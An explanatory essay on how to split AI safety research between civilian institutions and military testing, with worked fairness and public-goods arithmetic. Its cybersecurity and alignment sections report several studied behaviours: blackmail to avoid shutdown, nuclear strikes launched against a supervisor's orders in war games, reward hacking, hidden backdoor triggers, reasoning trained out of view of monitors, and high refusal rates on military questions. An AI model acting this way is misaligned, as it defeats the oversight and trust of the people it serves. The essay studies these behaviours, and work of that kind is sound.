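# Dividing AI safety research between civilian institutions and military testing

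## What work is being divided, and among whom?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail and how to detect and prevent those failures. Hospitals, banks and armed forces now use many of the same systems and face some of the same failures, such as software that an attacker can hijack or error rates that are higher for one group of people than for another. Other failures arise only in military missions. Governments have to decide how to divide the safety work between civilian institutions, which can publish most of what they find, and defence institutions, which can test under military conditions but must keep many results secret. Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, where responsibility for testing the most advanced models began to move in 2026 from a civilian standards body towards the National Security Agency.

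In March 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) hired Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to build Thunderforge, a prototype planning tool that shows what work there is to divide. According to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025), commanders would use it to plan campaigns, try out battle scenarios and anticipate threats. It runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Microsoft and Scale AI would supply the models, and the defence company Anduril the system that feeds them data. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for deterring China, would be among the first users.

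Before a staff officer relies on such a tool, someone has to test whether an outsider can trick it, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a document that the model will read. A university laboratory with access to the model could make a good start on this. Someone also has to check whether the tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others, say when it summarises reports in one language rather than another. A hospital buying a language model would want to know that too. Finally, someone has to find out whether the tool's advice still makes sense when an enemy is jamming the links that feed it and planting false reports. That test needs equipment, trained opponents and probably secret intelligence about what the enemy can do.

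Scale AI, the supplier in this case, had already done some of the work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company had joined the Pentagon a year earlier to test AI systems, and was then helping to build benchmark tests (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. That experience may well have been useful, but the work also lets a supplier help set the standards its customer will use to judge its products.

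### Four kinds of safety work

Broadly defined, AI safety means keeping an AI system from doing harm that its developers and operators did not intend, whether through error, misuse or attack. It includes alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the objectives that its developers and operators intend. Pentagon testers use "safety" more narrowly. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the testing of AI in realistic conditions, "system safety" concerns accidents, mistakes and misuse that could cause "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems". The word "unnecessary" is needed because some of these systems are designed to do harm. The manual covers security and fairness in separate entries.

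People who speak of AI safety work may mean any of four jobs, which need different skills and different facilities.

Basic research investigates why models fail and what kind of model would fail less. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists reasons why testers can no longer check many AI components comprehensively. Outputs are hard to predict, and a small change in the input can alter them. Some models are opaque, with billions of parameters (the numbers set during training), and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. These problems also arise in civilian AI systems.

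Building measurement methods means finding ways to quantify a concern about a model. For a model that finds vehicles in photographs, one measure is recall, the share of the vehicles present that the model finds. Another is precision, the share of the objects it flags that are vehicles. Suppose the test pictures contain 100 vehicles in desert and 100 in snow, and the model finds 95 in the desert and 60 in the snow. Its overall recall is 77.5 per cent, but calculating recall separately for each setting shows that the model is much weaker in snow. A hospital can use the same arithmetic to compare a model's performance across patients of different ethnic groups. Measuring a planning tool is much harder, because there is no known correct military plan to score its output against.

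Evaluating a model means applying such methods to one model, usually before or apart from its use in a product. The evaluator's main worry is that the developer has trained the model on the test data, by accident or on purpose. To prevent this, the manual calls for independent test data that shares no examples with the development data, that the developers never see, and that includes conditions unlike those in training.

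Testing a fielded system means testing the whole system as people will use it, including the model, the data feeds, the network, the screen and the officer reading it. Good results for the model alone do not establish that the whole system works. Under the manual, testers must examine how the model and user work together, including whether the user notices and reacts when the system behaves unexpectedly. They must also allow for changes made during installation, since engineers may compress a model to fit it onto military hardware.

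Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, judged the testing of AI "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, especially in safety-critical systems. They said the problem was not unique to the Department, and urged it to develop the science of testing with industry and universities. Their study predates the present generation of language models, but the guidebook's list of difficulties, drawn up more than five years later, suggests that the basic problem remained.

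### Tests and experiments

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the formal process a defence ministry uses to check that a system works and is fit for its intended use. The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide for officials who buy prototypes quickly, describes the fundamental purpose of T&E as enabling the US Department of Defense to acquire systems that help troops accomplish their mission. T&E therefore exists to inform a decision about a particular system, and any general knowledge it produces is a by-product.

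The longer term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) adds two checks. Verification compares a system with its specification; validation compares the specification with the need. The guidebook's authors apply the pair to training data as well. Data pass verification if they are good enough to train a credible model, and pass validation if they suit the intended use and environment. A clean, carefully labelled collection of peacetime photographs could pass the one and fail the other. (Confusingly, engineers also speak of "validation data" when they mean examples for tuning a model during training.)

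Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults while they are still easy to fix. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it before it is fielded. The legal definition, as reproduced by GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, calls for a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". For major acquisition programmes, the U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct that test, except to the extent that the Department plans for them to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The exception could be wide for language models if the maker's engineers keep the model running in wartime. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover Thunderforge, a prototype whose contract value the Department did not disclose.

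The boundary between developmental and operational testing has been getting less distinct for some time. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, recommends treating test and evaluation of AI as a process that starts when the system's life cycle does, rather than as a single event.

A military experiment can look just like a test from outside, with the same soldiers on the same training ground, but its aim is to learn what a system can do and how to use it, not to pass or fail it. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008), written for military testers, links tests to acquisition, where they measure how far a design has succeeded, and experiments to the exploration of new concepts and capabilities. An experimenter changes something and looks for the effect. In Kass's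 example, a unit hunts for targets with its old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second. If it finds more targets on the second day, the cause may be the new sensors or simply the operators' extra day of practice. A better design would vary the order or add a control group.

A tester would check whether Thunderforge meets its stated requirements. An experimenter might give it to one planning staff but not another, then compare their plans. Kass also notes that no single experiment can satisfy every demand of validity. Tight control makes it easier to detect a change and find its cause, but usually makes the result harder to apply to real operations. He therefore proposes a series of experiments, some controlled and some realistic. This hints at a division of labour, although Kass was writing about experiments within the armed forces.

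### The institutions

On the civilian side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian model-testing unit, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The National Science Foundation funds basic research, mostly at universities.

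The Department of Defense includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research, much of it by companies and universities. Several of the department's offices share responsibility for testing. An under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing of the larger programmes. A Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, which each service's own test agency plans and carries out. A Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on methods for testing AI. In this debate, "civilian" refers to institutions whose work serves the public at large rather than a military mission. It cannot simply mean people out of uniform, because by law the operational test director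 comes from civilian life.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a non-profit laboratory that works for a government sponsor, with limits on what it can do for others. Tarraf and colleagues did their study at one, the National Defense Research Institute at RAND. MITRE, which helped the developmental test office prepare the 2025 briefing, runs others.

AI companies build the models, test them before release and know the most about how they were trained. Universities carry out much of the open basic research and train the researchers the other groups want to hire. Independent evaluators are non-profit or commercial groups that test models they did not build, often with access that the developer has to grant.

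### Why commercial models complicate the division

A defence ministry typically writes the specification for a tank or missile, pays for the design and is the main customer, so it can demand the drawings. The core technology in AI, by contrast, is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a company has usually built for a worldwide market. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a presidential directive of June 2026. In the piece, Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a very large buyer of systems that others designed and that it could neither build itself nor easily give up.

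*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records about agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the resulting prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements for those networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies, while Breaking Defense (2026) lists eight because Oracle joined later the same day. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over limits on military use.

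Often no single company supplies everything that needs testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and the cloud computers underneath it. A fault can lie in the model, in another firm's software or in the connection between them. What a model can do also depends on the system it runs on. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one US official's claim that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. On those systems, the official could not build agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of actions) or connect the Pentagon's AI portal to an inbox. This is one person's impression, but a civilian evaluation of a model with all its tools attached would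 cover something rather different from what this official had at work.

Test and evaluation is supposed to establish whether a system is fit for its intended use, but the intended use of a general-purpose model is hard to pin down. Tarraf and colleagues sorted military AI into enterprise uses (such as office work), mission support, and operational uses, based on the operating environment, available resources, tempo, and consequences of failure. The same company's model may now be used in more than one of these categories, and a test that clears it for drafting memos is little evidence that it is fit for planning a campaign.

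Under the 2024 manual, testers are to help shape contracts that give them access to training data, model architectures and trained parameters. A company whose model has millions of other customers has strong commercial reasons to refuse. Without access to the training data, a tester cannot be sure that it doesn't contain the test questions. The manual, as issued in December 2024, also does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, and the guidebook leaves most of that subject to later editions. The Department hired Scale AI for Thunderforge within weeks of the guidebook's date, before the Department's main test guidance covered the generative AI it was buying.

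Finally, the models keep changing. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that new capabilities arrive faster than an acquisition system built around hardware can handle. Schmidt approved the 2024 manual as director of operational testing. At the end of August 2026 the Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the same portal that day, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Less than two weeks later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and that the Department therefore wanted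 several suppliers.

Earlier test results may no longer hold after a model is replaced or updated. The June 2026 directive bars companies from materially modifying a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval, so testers would at least know when to test again. If the government withholds approval, the old results stay relevant, but troops are left with an older model.

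## Which safety problems are shared, and which belong to a military mission?

Some weaknesses of a commercial model matter in much the same way in a hospital as in a military headquarters, but others become a different problem when an officer uses the model's output to decide where to send troops or what to attack.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine moving a system from a civilian job to a military one, and to ask whether the move changes any of the following:

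- the cause of the failure;
- the evidence that testers need before they can call the failure rare enough;
- the error rate that users can tolerate.

A failure is a shared safety problem if its causes, evidence and tolerable rate are the same in civilian and military use. Both kinds of users face it, and the same research can reduce it. It is a mission-specific problem if any of these depends on a particular military task and setting. Few problems are entirely one or the other. Usually anyone can use the same method, but the threshold and test environment depend on the mission.

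Researchers could, for example, investigate the cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly, by comparing military and civilian users. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public on both this tendency and the opposite one, rejecting a machine's advice too readily. One reason to expect a difference is that the average officer may know too little about AI to judge its risks. If officers and civilians over-rely on AI for the same reasons, research on either group will help the other, though a hospital and an artillery unit could still reasonably tolerate different amounts of over-reliance.

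*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collects 240 testing practices from the literature and identifies eight assumptions behind them about the system under test. An example of such an assumption would be that a system behaves the same way each time it gets the same input. For each assumption, the paper describes how AI agents violate it and what the resulting gap in testing could mean for a commander directing forces. A bank testing its own agents could reuse most of the analysis of how agents violate the assumptions, but it would have to redo the analysis of the consequences.

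A military mission can raise the tolerable error rate as well as lower it, because delay can also do harm in war. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 talk by Andrew Lohn of RAND as saying that defence acquisition demands stricter safety than commercial systems do. But the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

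### Fairness

Of the many meanings of fairness, the easiest to measure is whether a system makes mistakes more often about one group than another. Suppose an army uses a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to pick out combatants in two districts, each with 10,000 civilians and 50 combatants. In each district, the classifier finds 45 of the combatants (90 per cent). It wrongly flags 100 civilians (1 per cent) in the first district and 300 (3 per cent) in the second.

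The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is therefore 45 / (45 + 100), or 31 per cent, in the first district and 45 / (45 + 300), or 13 per cent, in the second. Even in the first district, where the classifier is 99 per cent accurate on civilians, more than two flags in three point to a civilian because combatants are so rare. If a laboratory tested the same classifier on 1,000 civilians and 1,000 combatants from each district, about 99 per cent of the flags would be right for the first district and 97 per cent for the second, and the laboratory could easily miss both the danger to civilians and the difference between the districts.

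All of this arithmetic applies to both civilian and military systems, and so do many of the causes of bias. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to how people use a system. Civilian software can pick up bias from all three sources.

Whether 13 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, M the harm done by ignoring a real case, and H the harm done by acting on a false one. The expected harm is pM if the flag is ignored and (1 − p)H if it is acted on, so acting does less expected harm when p is greater than H / (H + M). A bank might judge that missing a fraud is 50 times as bad as making a needless phone call to a customer. Its threshold is then 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so flags that are right 13 per cent of the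 time are well worth acting on.

H and M are harder to assign for an attack, and the law of armed conflict does not leave them to a commander's private estimate. The rule of distinction limits attacks to military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and another rule requires constant care to spare civilians. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that armed forces risk violating these rules if they rely on overly general target profiles without doing everything feasible to verify each target. A flag with a 31 per cent chance of being right might justify a closer look by drone, but it is hard to see how it could justify firing.

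Civilian law can also impose requirements that a statistic does not measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation of accuracy for specific groups of people. It gives the hypothetical example of a recruitment tool whose maker promises to select minority candidates at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The person overseeing the tool would still have to follow European discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The same measurement can therefore be used in different settings, but the law governing each use has to determine what result is acceptable.

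The harder military problem is ground truth, the correct answers testers use to score a system. A bank usually learns eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, but an army may never learn whether the man its software flagged was a fighter, especially if the fighters wear no uniforms. The target profile must then rest on assumptions about behaviour, and Bruun and Bo describe how these can go wrong. A designer might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, though migrant workers use them heavily. Or a system's training data might lead it to classify groups of armed men as targets, when some of them are hunting or celebrating. If the people labelling the test data share the designer's assumption, they will count those false flags as correct, and the measured error rate will be misleadingly low.

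Bias can also lead a system to undercount civilians. If the training data contains few people in wheelchairs, a system that estimates how many civilians are near a target may fail to detect them. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another. It would then count 100 people as 95 or 70, depending on the group, and the commander would judge proportionality from the wrong number. More representative data would help, but Bruun and Bo point out that gathering it means collecting more information about local people, which intrudes on their privacy.

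### Turning "equitable" into a test

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, drafted a principle that the Department of Defense's AI should be "equitable". The *DIB AI Principles supporting document* explains that the board chose "equitable" over "fair" because the Department does not want its fights to be fair. The board expected the principle to apply more to non-combat systems, such as software that recommends people for promotion on the basis of biased historical records. It also thought some bias desirable, since a targeting system should be biased towards hitting enemy combatants and away from harming civilians.

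In the version it adopted in 2020, the Department promised "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. The advisers' draft had explicitly covered combat systems and harm to persons, but the adopted sentence mentions neither. It also gives testers little to check, because an official can show that the Department took deliberate steps without showing that they had any effect.

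Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that policy offices work with engineers to translate principles such as "equitability" into performance parameters that testers can assess. Wallin expects the procedures to be highly specific to each kind of system, and suggests that testers share case studies to build common experience.

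A usable requirement for the classifier above would have to specify the groups, the type of error, the conditions and the limit. For example, it might allow the system to wrongly flag at most one civilian in 1,000 from each district, in video taken from the expected height and in the expected weather. That limit is a tenth of the classifier's rate in the first district, but a system that just met it would still wrongly flag ten civilians in each district.

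The requirement also has to state how many people the test must include. With 100 civilians from each district, testers would expect one false flag in the first and three in the second. By chance, the first district would show at least as many false flags as the second in more than one test in five, so a real threefold gap could easily go unnoticed. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need to test about 3,000 civilians from each district with no false flags. A university can work out these numbers, but finding 3,000 representative people and labelling them correctly requires knowledge of the place where the army expects to operate.

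It is unclear how much of the principle survives. The Department's January 2026 strategy says that "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion and social ideology have no place" in the Department, and orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. It does not mention the 2020 principle by name, but calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, to be used as a primary criterion in buying models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of the June directive, similarly promises that national security agencies will never use AI to embed ideological bias.

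Objectivity also has to be defined in measurable terms. Dalton, a critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, called the 90-day deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. The 2019 advisers had gone further, warning that no AI system is free of values, since someone has to choose its data and its measures of success. Still, a classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of one population's civilians produces false information about them. Even an official who dislikes the word "equitable" would have good reason to want that error rate measured.

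### Cybersecurity

AI systems have the ordinary weaknesses of software and some of their own. In data poisoning, an attacker slips material into the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants, perhaps a hidden response to a particular signal. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read. This can succeed because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. An adversarial input is an image, sound or text that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make the model misread it.

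None of these attacks depends on who owns the system. A bank and a command post may well use the same model, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on the other.

| Attack | At a bank | At a command post |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Criminals get false records into the data that trains a fraud detector | An enemy plants misleading pictures in the data that trains a vehicle detector |
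| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a loan application tells an assistant to recommend approval | Hidden text in a captured document tells an assistant to leave a unit out of its summary |
| Adversarial input | An altered photograph fools an identity check | A painted pattern makes a missile launcher look like a lorry to the software |

Research on why these attacks work and how to defend against them is therefore among the clearest examples of a shared problem. A military mission mostly changes who the attacker is. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, describes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* how Chinese campaigns such as Volt Typhoon use the stolen credentials of legitimate users to move around inside a network. Such intruders could try to alter the output of AI systems inside the Department, or target the companies that train and tailor them. The June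 2026 directive aims to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Theft can make manipulation easier, because an enemy with a stolen copy of a model can practise attacks on it in private.

A year without incidents is much weaker evidence of security for a command post than for a bank. Criminals who want money have to keep attacking, and a bank learns from each attempt, but a state may find a flaw and save it for the first day of a war. The difference is partly one of degree, because states attack banks too.

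Classified networks make some safety problems easier and others harder. Separation from the public internet closes off many routes of attack, although captured documents and intelligence reports still come in from outside. Repairs may be slower, because a fix that reaches a company's civilian customers overnight may have to wait for the approval that the June directive requires. Users may also be a threat. Eoyang points out that Edward Snowden needed years to learn how the NSA's systems worked, whereas an AI tool trained on military network designs could help a novice find the gaps. Banks also worry about disloyal staff, but their AI assistants do not contain secrets like military network designs.

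### Alignment

A model that an enemy has poisoned can behave much like one that has learned the wrong objective. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Withers, Kim and Chiu, notes that many of the same tools can detect and limit both problems. But misalignment can arise from ordinary training, without an enemy, and it may get worse as a model becomes more capable. For example, if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version may find more of them.

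The paper illustrates the basic mechanisms with experiments that had nothing to do with war. In one, researchers rewarded a robot arm when human viewers thought it had grasped an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In another, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. A system used by a hospital or an army could fail in either way.

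Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The argument for treating national security differently is that military and intelligence work routinely calls for behaviour that conflicts with each of these aims. A model may have to withhold information from a user who lacks the right clearance, help deceive an enemy to protect an operation, and support the use of force against legitimate targets. The right behaviour therefore depends on who has authorised what, and training a model to judge that is harder than training it never to deceive anyone. Withers, Kim and Chiu also worry that secrecy, deception and rule-breaking could spread from situations where a commander has authorised them to situations where nobody has.

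Some of these problems also arise in civilian work. A hospital's model must refuse to show a patient's records to the wrong person, and a law firm's must keep one client's affairs from another. Developers have been writing explicit rules about whose instructions take priority, which should help all of these customers. Civilian equivalents of authorised deception and force are harder to find. The concern that such behaviour could spread beyond its approved use has some indirect support. The paper cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became more likely to sabotage and deceive in other situations. Whether deception approved by a lawful authority would have the same effect is a separate question. The paper notes that research on whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely is limited.

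The clearest evidence that civilian safety training can fit military work badly comes from refusals, but measured refusal rates vary widely. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study by a company that builds military models, found refusal rates of up to 98.2 per cent on questions that veterans had chosen as likely to be refused. The two sets of questions are so different that neither figure shows how often a model would refuse an ordinary staff officer's questions.

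Johns and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge of the rules. Average accuracy ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent, and the models were worse at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty than at picking out facts. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what constrains it. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer and still be unable to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a particular case. The researchers accept much of this, and interpret a high score as competence on structured questions, not as readiness for autonomous use.

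### Escalation and unfamiliar conditions

A planning tool can follow its instructions, break no law and still recommend steps that turn a crisis into a war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested models in simulated nuclear crises and rated their actions on a scale where 450 marked the start of tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. All the models made nuclear threats, but they differed greatly in how willing they were to carry them out. Claude never went above 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action that a random accident built into the simulation then escalated. No model offered even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The study suggests that training may have made concession harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

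*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. In one set, every model showed statistically significant escalation at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In another set, some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The paper concludes that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions leading to catastrophic escalation.

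War games for language models must simplify real conflicts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests how the language used to address a model affects its decision. Two fictional countries compete over a resource called "oranium", and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. The model makes a single decision in the tenth round, after a fixed history, so any difference in its choice must come from the language. The researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models would not answer a direct question about launching a strike. The design is well controlled, but a launch removes the opponent and ends the game, an outcome no real government could count on.

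Civilian and military systems may share the cause of escalation. A model that cannot concede would also be a poor negotiator for a company. Civilian markets have also faced the problem of machines reacting to one another too fast for people to step in. The Defense Innovation Board pointed to the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices hit preset limits, and suggested military equivalents, such as caps on the force a system may use.

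Escalation is specific to the military mission in the evidence available and theRATE of error that is tolerable. There are no records of nuclear wars against which to check a model's advice. To be 95 per cent confident that a model would recommend an unjustified launch in fewer than one crisis in 1,000, officials would need to run about 3,000 simulated crises without such a recommendation, and the result would apply only to simulated crises. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would probably be far too high.

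Unfamiliar conditions cause trouble for every AI system. A hospital that replaces its scanner may find that its diagnostic software gets worse, much as the agent in the obstacle course failed when the coin moved. In war, an enemy also looks for the changes that will do the most damage. Lohn's 2019 talk made a similar distinction, listing attacks on a system's algorithms, implementation or data separately from unforeseen environments. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the *ARMOR 2025* questions do not cover deception by an adversary or disrupted communications. Civilian researchers can study why models perform badly when conditions change, but testers need a fairly realistic version of a particular enemy's tricks to learn how a particular tool handles them.

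### Is the line too blurred to use?

A sceptic could accept every example so far and still doubt that the distinction is useful, partly because "military" does not describe a single mission. The Pentagon runs payrolls, hospitals and promotion boards, and Eoyang argues that safeguards must vary across everything from business systems to command and control. *ARMOR 2025*, a benchmark built for the military, includes a question about a senior officer's financial disclosure form. Civilian users also differ, since a bank and a hospital are subject to different laws and tolerate different errors.

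This is a good argument against sorting problems by who owns the computer, but a weaker one against sorting them by task. Promotion software at the Pentagon can fail for much the same reasons as promotion software at a large company, and testers can use much the same evidence, so most of its problems are shared even though its users are military.

It is also hard to know how much difference should count. Lohn met the same difficulty when he proposed licensing AI systems for particular tasks, as governments license people. Someone would have to decide which tasks are different enough to need separate licences, and how far a system or its surroundings could change before it needed a new one. In 2019 he thought the measurements needed for these decisions were not mature enough. Testers can settle some borderline cases by experiment. If a model's score on a civilian test reliably predicts its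 performance in a military exercise, civilian and military testers can share that test. Johns and colleagues suggest that models with high civilian safety scores can have little military use, but they compared the models only on their own military questions.

Shared and military-specific safety problems may be hardest to keep separate in alignment. If a company produces a reliably honest model and then retrains it so that a military customer can use it for authorised deception, the retraining could undo some of the model's honesty. An institution that tested the original model for honesty would have to repeat its tests on the retrained version. This is less of a worry for prompt injection or unequal error rates, because setting a stricter limit for a military task does not by itself change the model.

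Calling a problem mission-specific does not determine who should work on it. Johns and colleagues, at Virginia Tech university, used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to draft the questions about the conduct of war from published military documents, then checked the drafts by hand. The Office of Naval Research and the civilian National Science Foundation supported the work.

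## Why do shared safety research openly and together?

A bank, a hospital and an army that run the same language model would all benefit from a better defence against prompt injection, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for it. Economists call such a defence a public good because one user can apply it without leaving less for the others, and its inventors have no practical way to charge for it once they have published it. Markets tend to supply too little of public goods.

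Suppose a method for detecting hidden instructions costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five users. A user who paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so none would do it. If all five split the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead, for a total gain of $10 million. But each would be tempted to let the others pay. If four users paid $2.5 million each, they would still gain $1.5 million apiece, while the fifth would get the full $4 million benefit for free. If all five wait for the others, nobody develops the method. A government can solve this by paying for the work out of taxes.

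Publication also lets criminals and hostile states read the method. If this causes a loss of L, the five users' gain falls to 10 − L. When L exceeds 10, they would be better off without the method than with a published one.

L should include only the harm that publication adds. Suppose a successful attack would do harm of 40, and attackers have a 30 per cent chance of finding a way past the defence without reading the published method. If reading it raises their chance to 50 per cent, L is 0.2 × 40 = 8, and users still gain 2 overall from publication. If it raises their chance to 60 per cent, L is 12 and users lose 2 overall.

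The five could also share the method privately and, if they kept it secret, gain the full 10, so the case for publishing depends on its effects on everyone else. With three more users outside the group, each gaining 4, publishing adds 12 in benefits and 8 in losses, so it is worth doing. This calculation leaves out the chance that a secret shared by five organisations will leak, and any mistakes that outsiders would have found.

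Who bears the loss also matters. If all 8 falls on the army, the army contributes 2, gains 4 and loses 8, which leaves it 6 worse off even though the five users together are 2 better off. A defence agency can therefore have sound reasons to oppose a publication that would benefit the country, while a civilian agency that bears none of the loss may be too ready to publish.

### What companies leave undone

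CNAS argues that competition will make AI companies invest too little in alignment, though it accepts that they have a commercial reason to work on it, since poor alignment could limit how useful their products are. The companies have the researchers, computers and models, but hundreds of billions of dollars in their valuations depend on visible signs that one model is better than another. A company that moves researchers and computing power from its next release to a problem that may only matter later risks falling behind, even if its managers know that the industry is doing too little. Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether a company's alignment work is adequate, so a company that does more may get little credit for it.

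This argument rests on incentives rather than spending figures, and companies do publish a good deal of safety research. Much of the evidence CNAS uses comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Competition has not stopped companies from doing such work, but it plausibly affects how much they do and which problems they choose, because a company gains most from research it can apply to its next model.

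DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives a different reason for public funding. According to its guide for university researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), the special demands of national security create problems that private industry neglects because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's manager, Marge (2026), put it more bluntly on a slide in *Frontier AI for National Security*, a conference talk to researchers who study dialogue systems: "The market will not solve this organically".

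CNAS's argument applies to shared safety problems, where many people would benefit from a solution but no company would gain enough to fund one. DARPA's argument applies to mission-specific problems, where a single customer wants the result, can pay for it as it pays for a missile, and has less need to publish it. DARPA's argument therefore supports government funding but does not, by itself, support openness.

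### Experts, mistakes and duplicated work

Most of the people who could do this research work outside government. CNAS says technical AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, and suggests giving some experts security clearances in advance so that agencies could call on them in a crisis. Classified research can use only people who have or can get a clearance, while anyone with the skill and a computer can work on a published problem, including people who would never apply for a government job.

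Publishing research also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments that put leading models in charge of email at a simulated company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and could use this to avoid being shut down. Models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics objected that the scenario was unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many strong cues. CNAS still takes the result seriously, because a failure in a contrived situation makes it harder to promise good behaviour in an ordinary one. An official who read about the same result in a secret report might never have heard the objections.

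Defence buyers can use civilian findings directly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. Drawing on published research by OpenAI and others, CNAS warns that if buyers reject any model that shows such signs, developers might train their models to stop writing down the bad reasoning, which would leave the behaviour unchanged and harder to spot.

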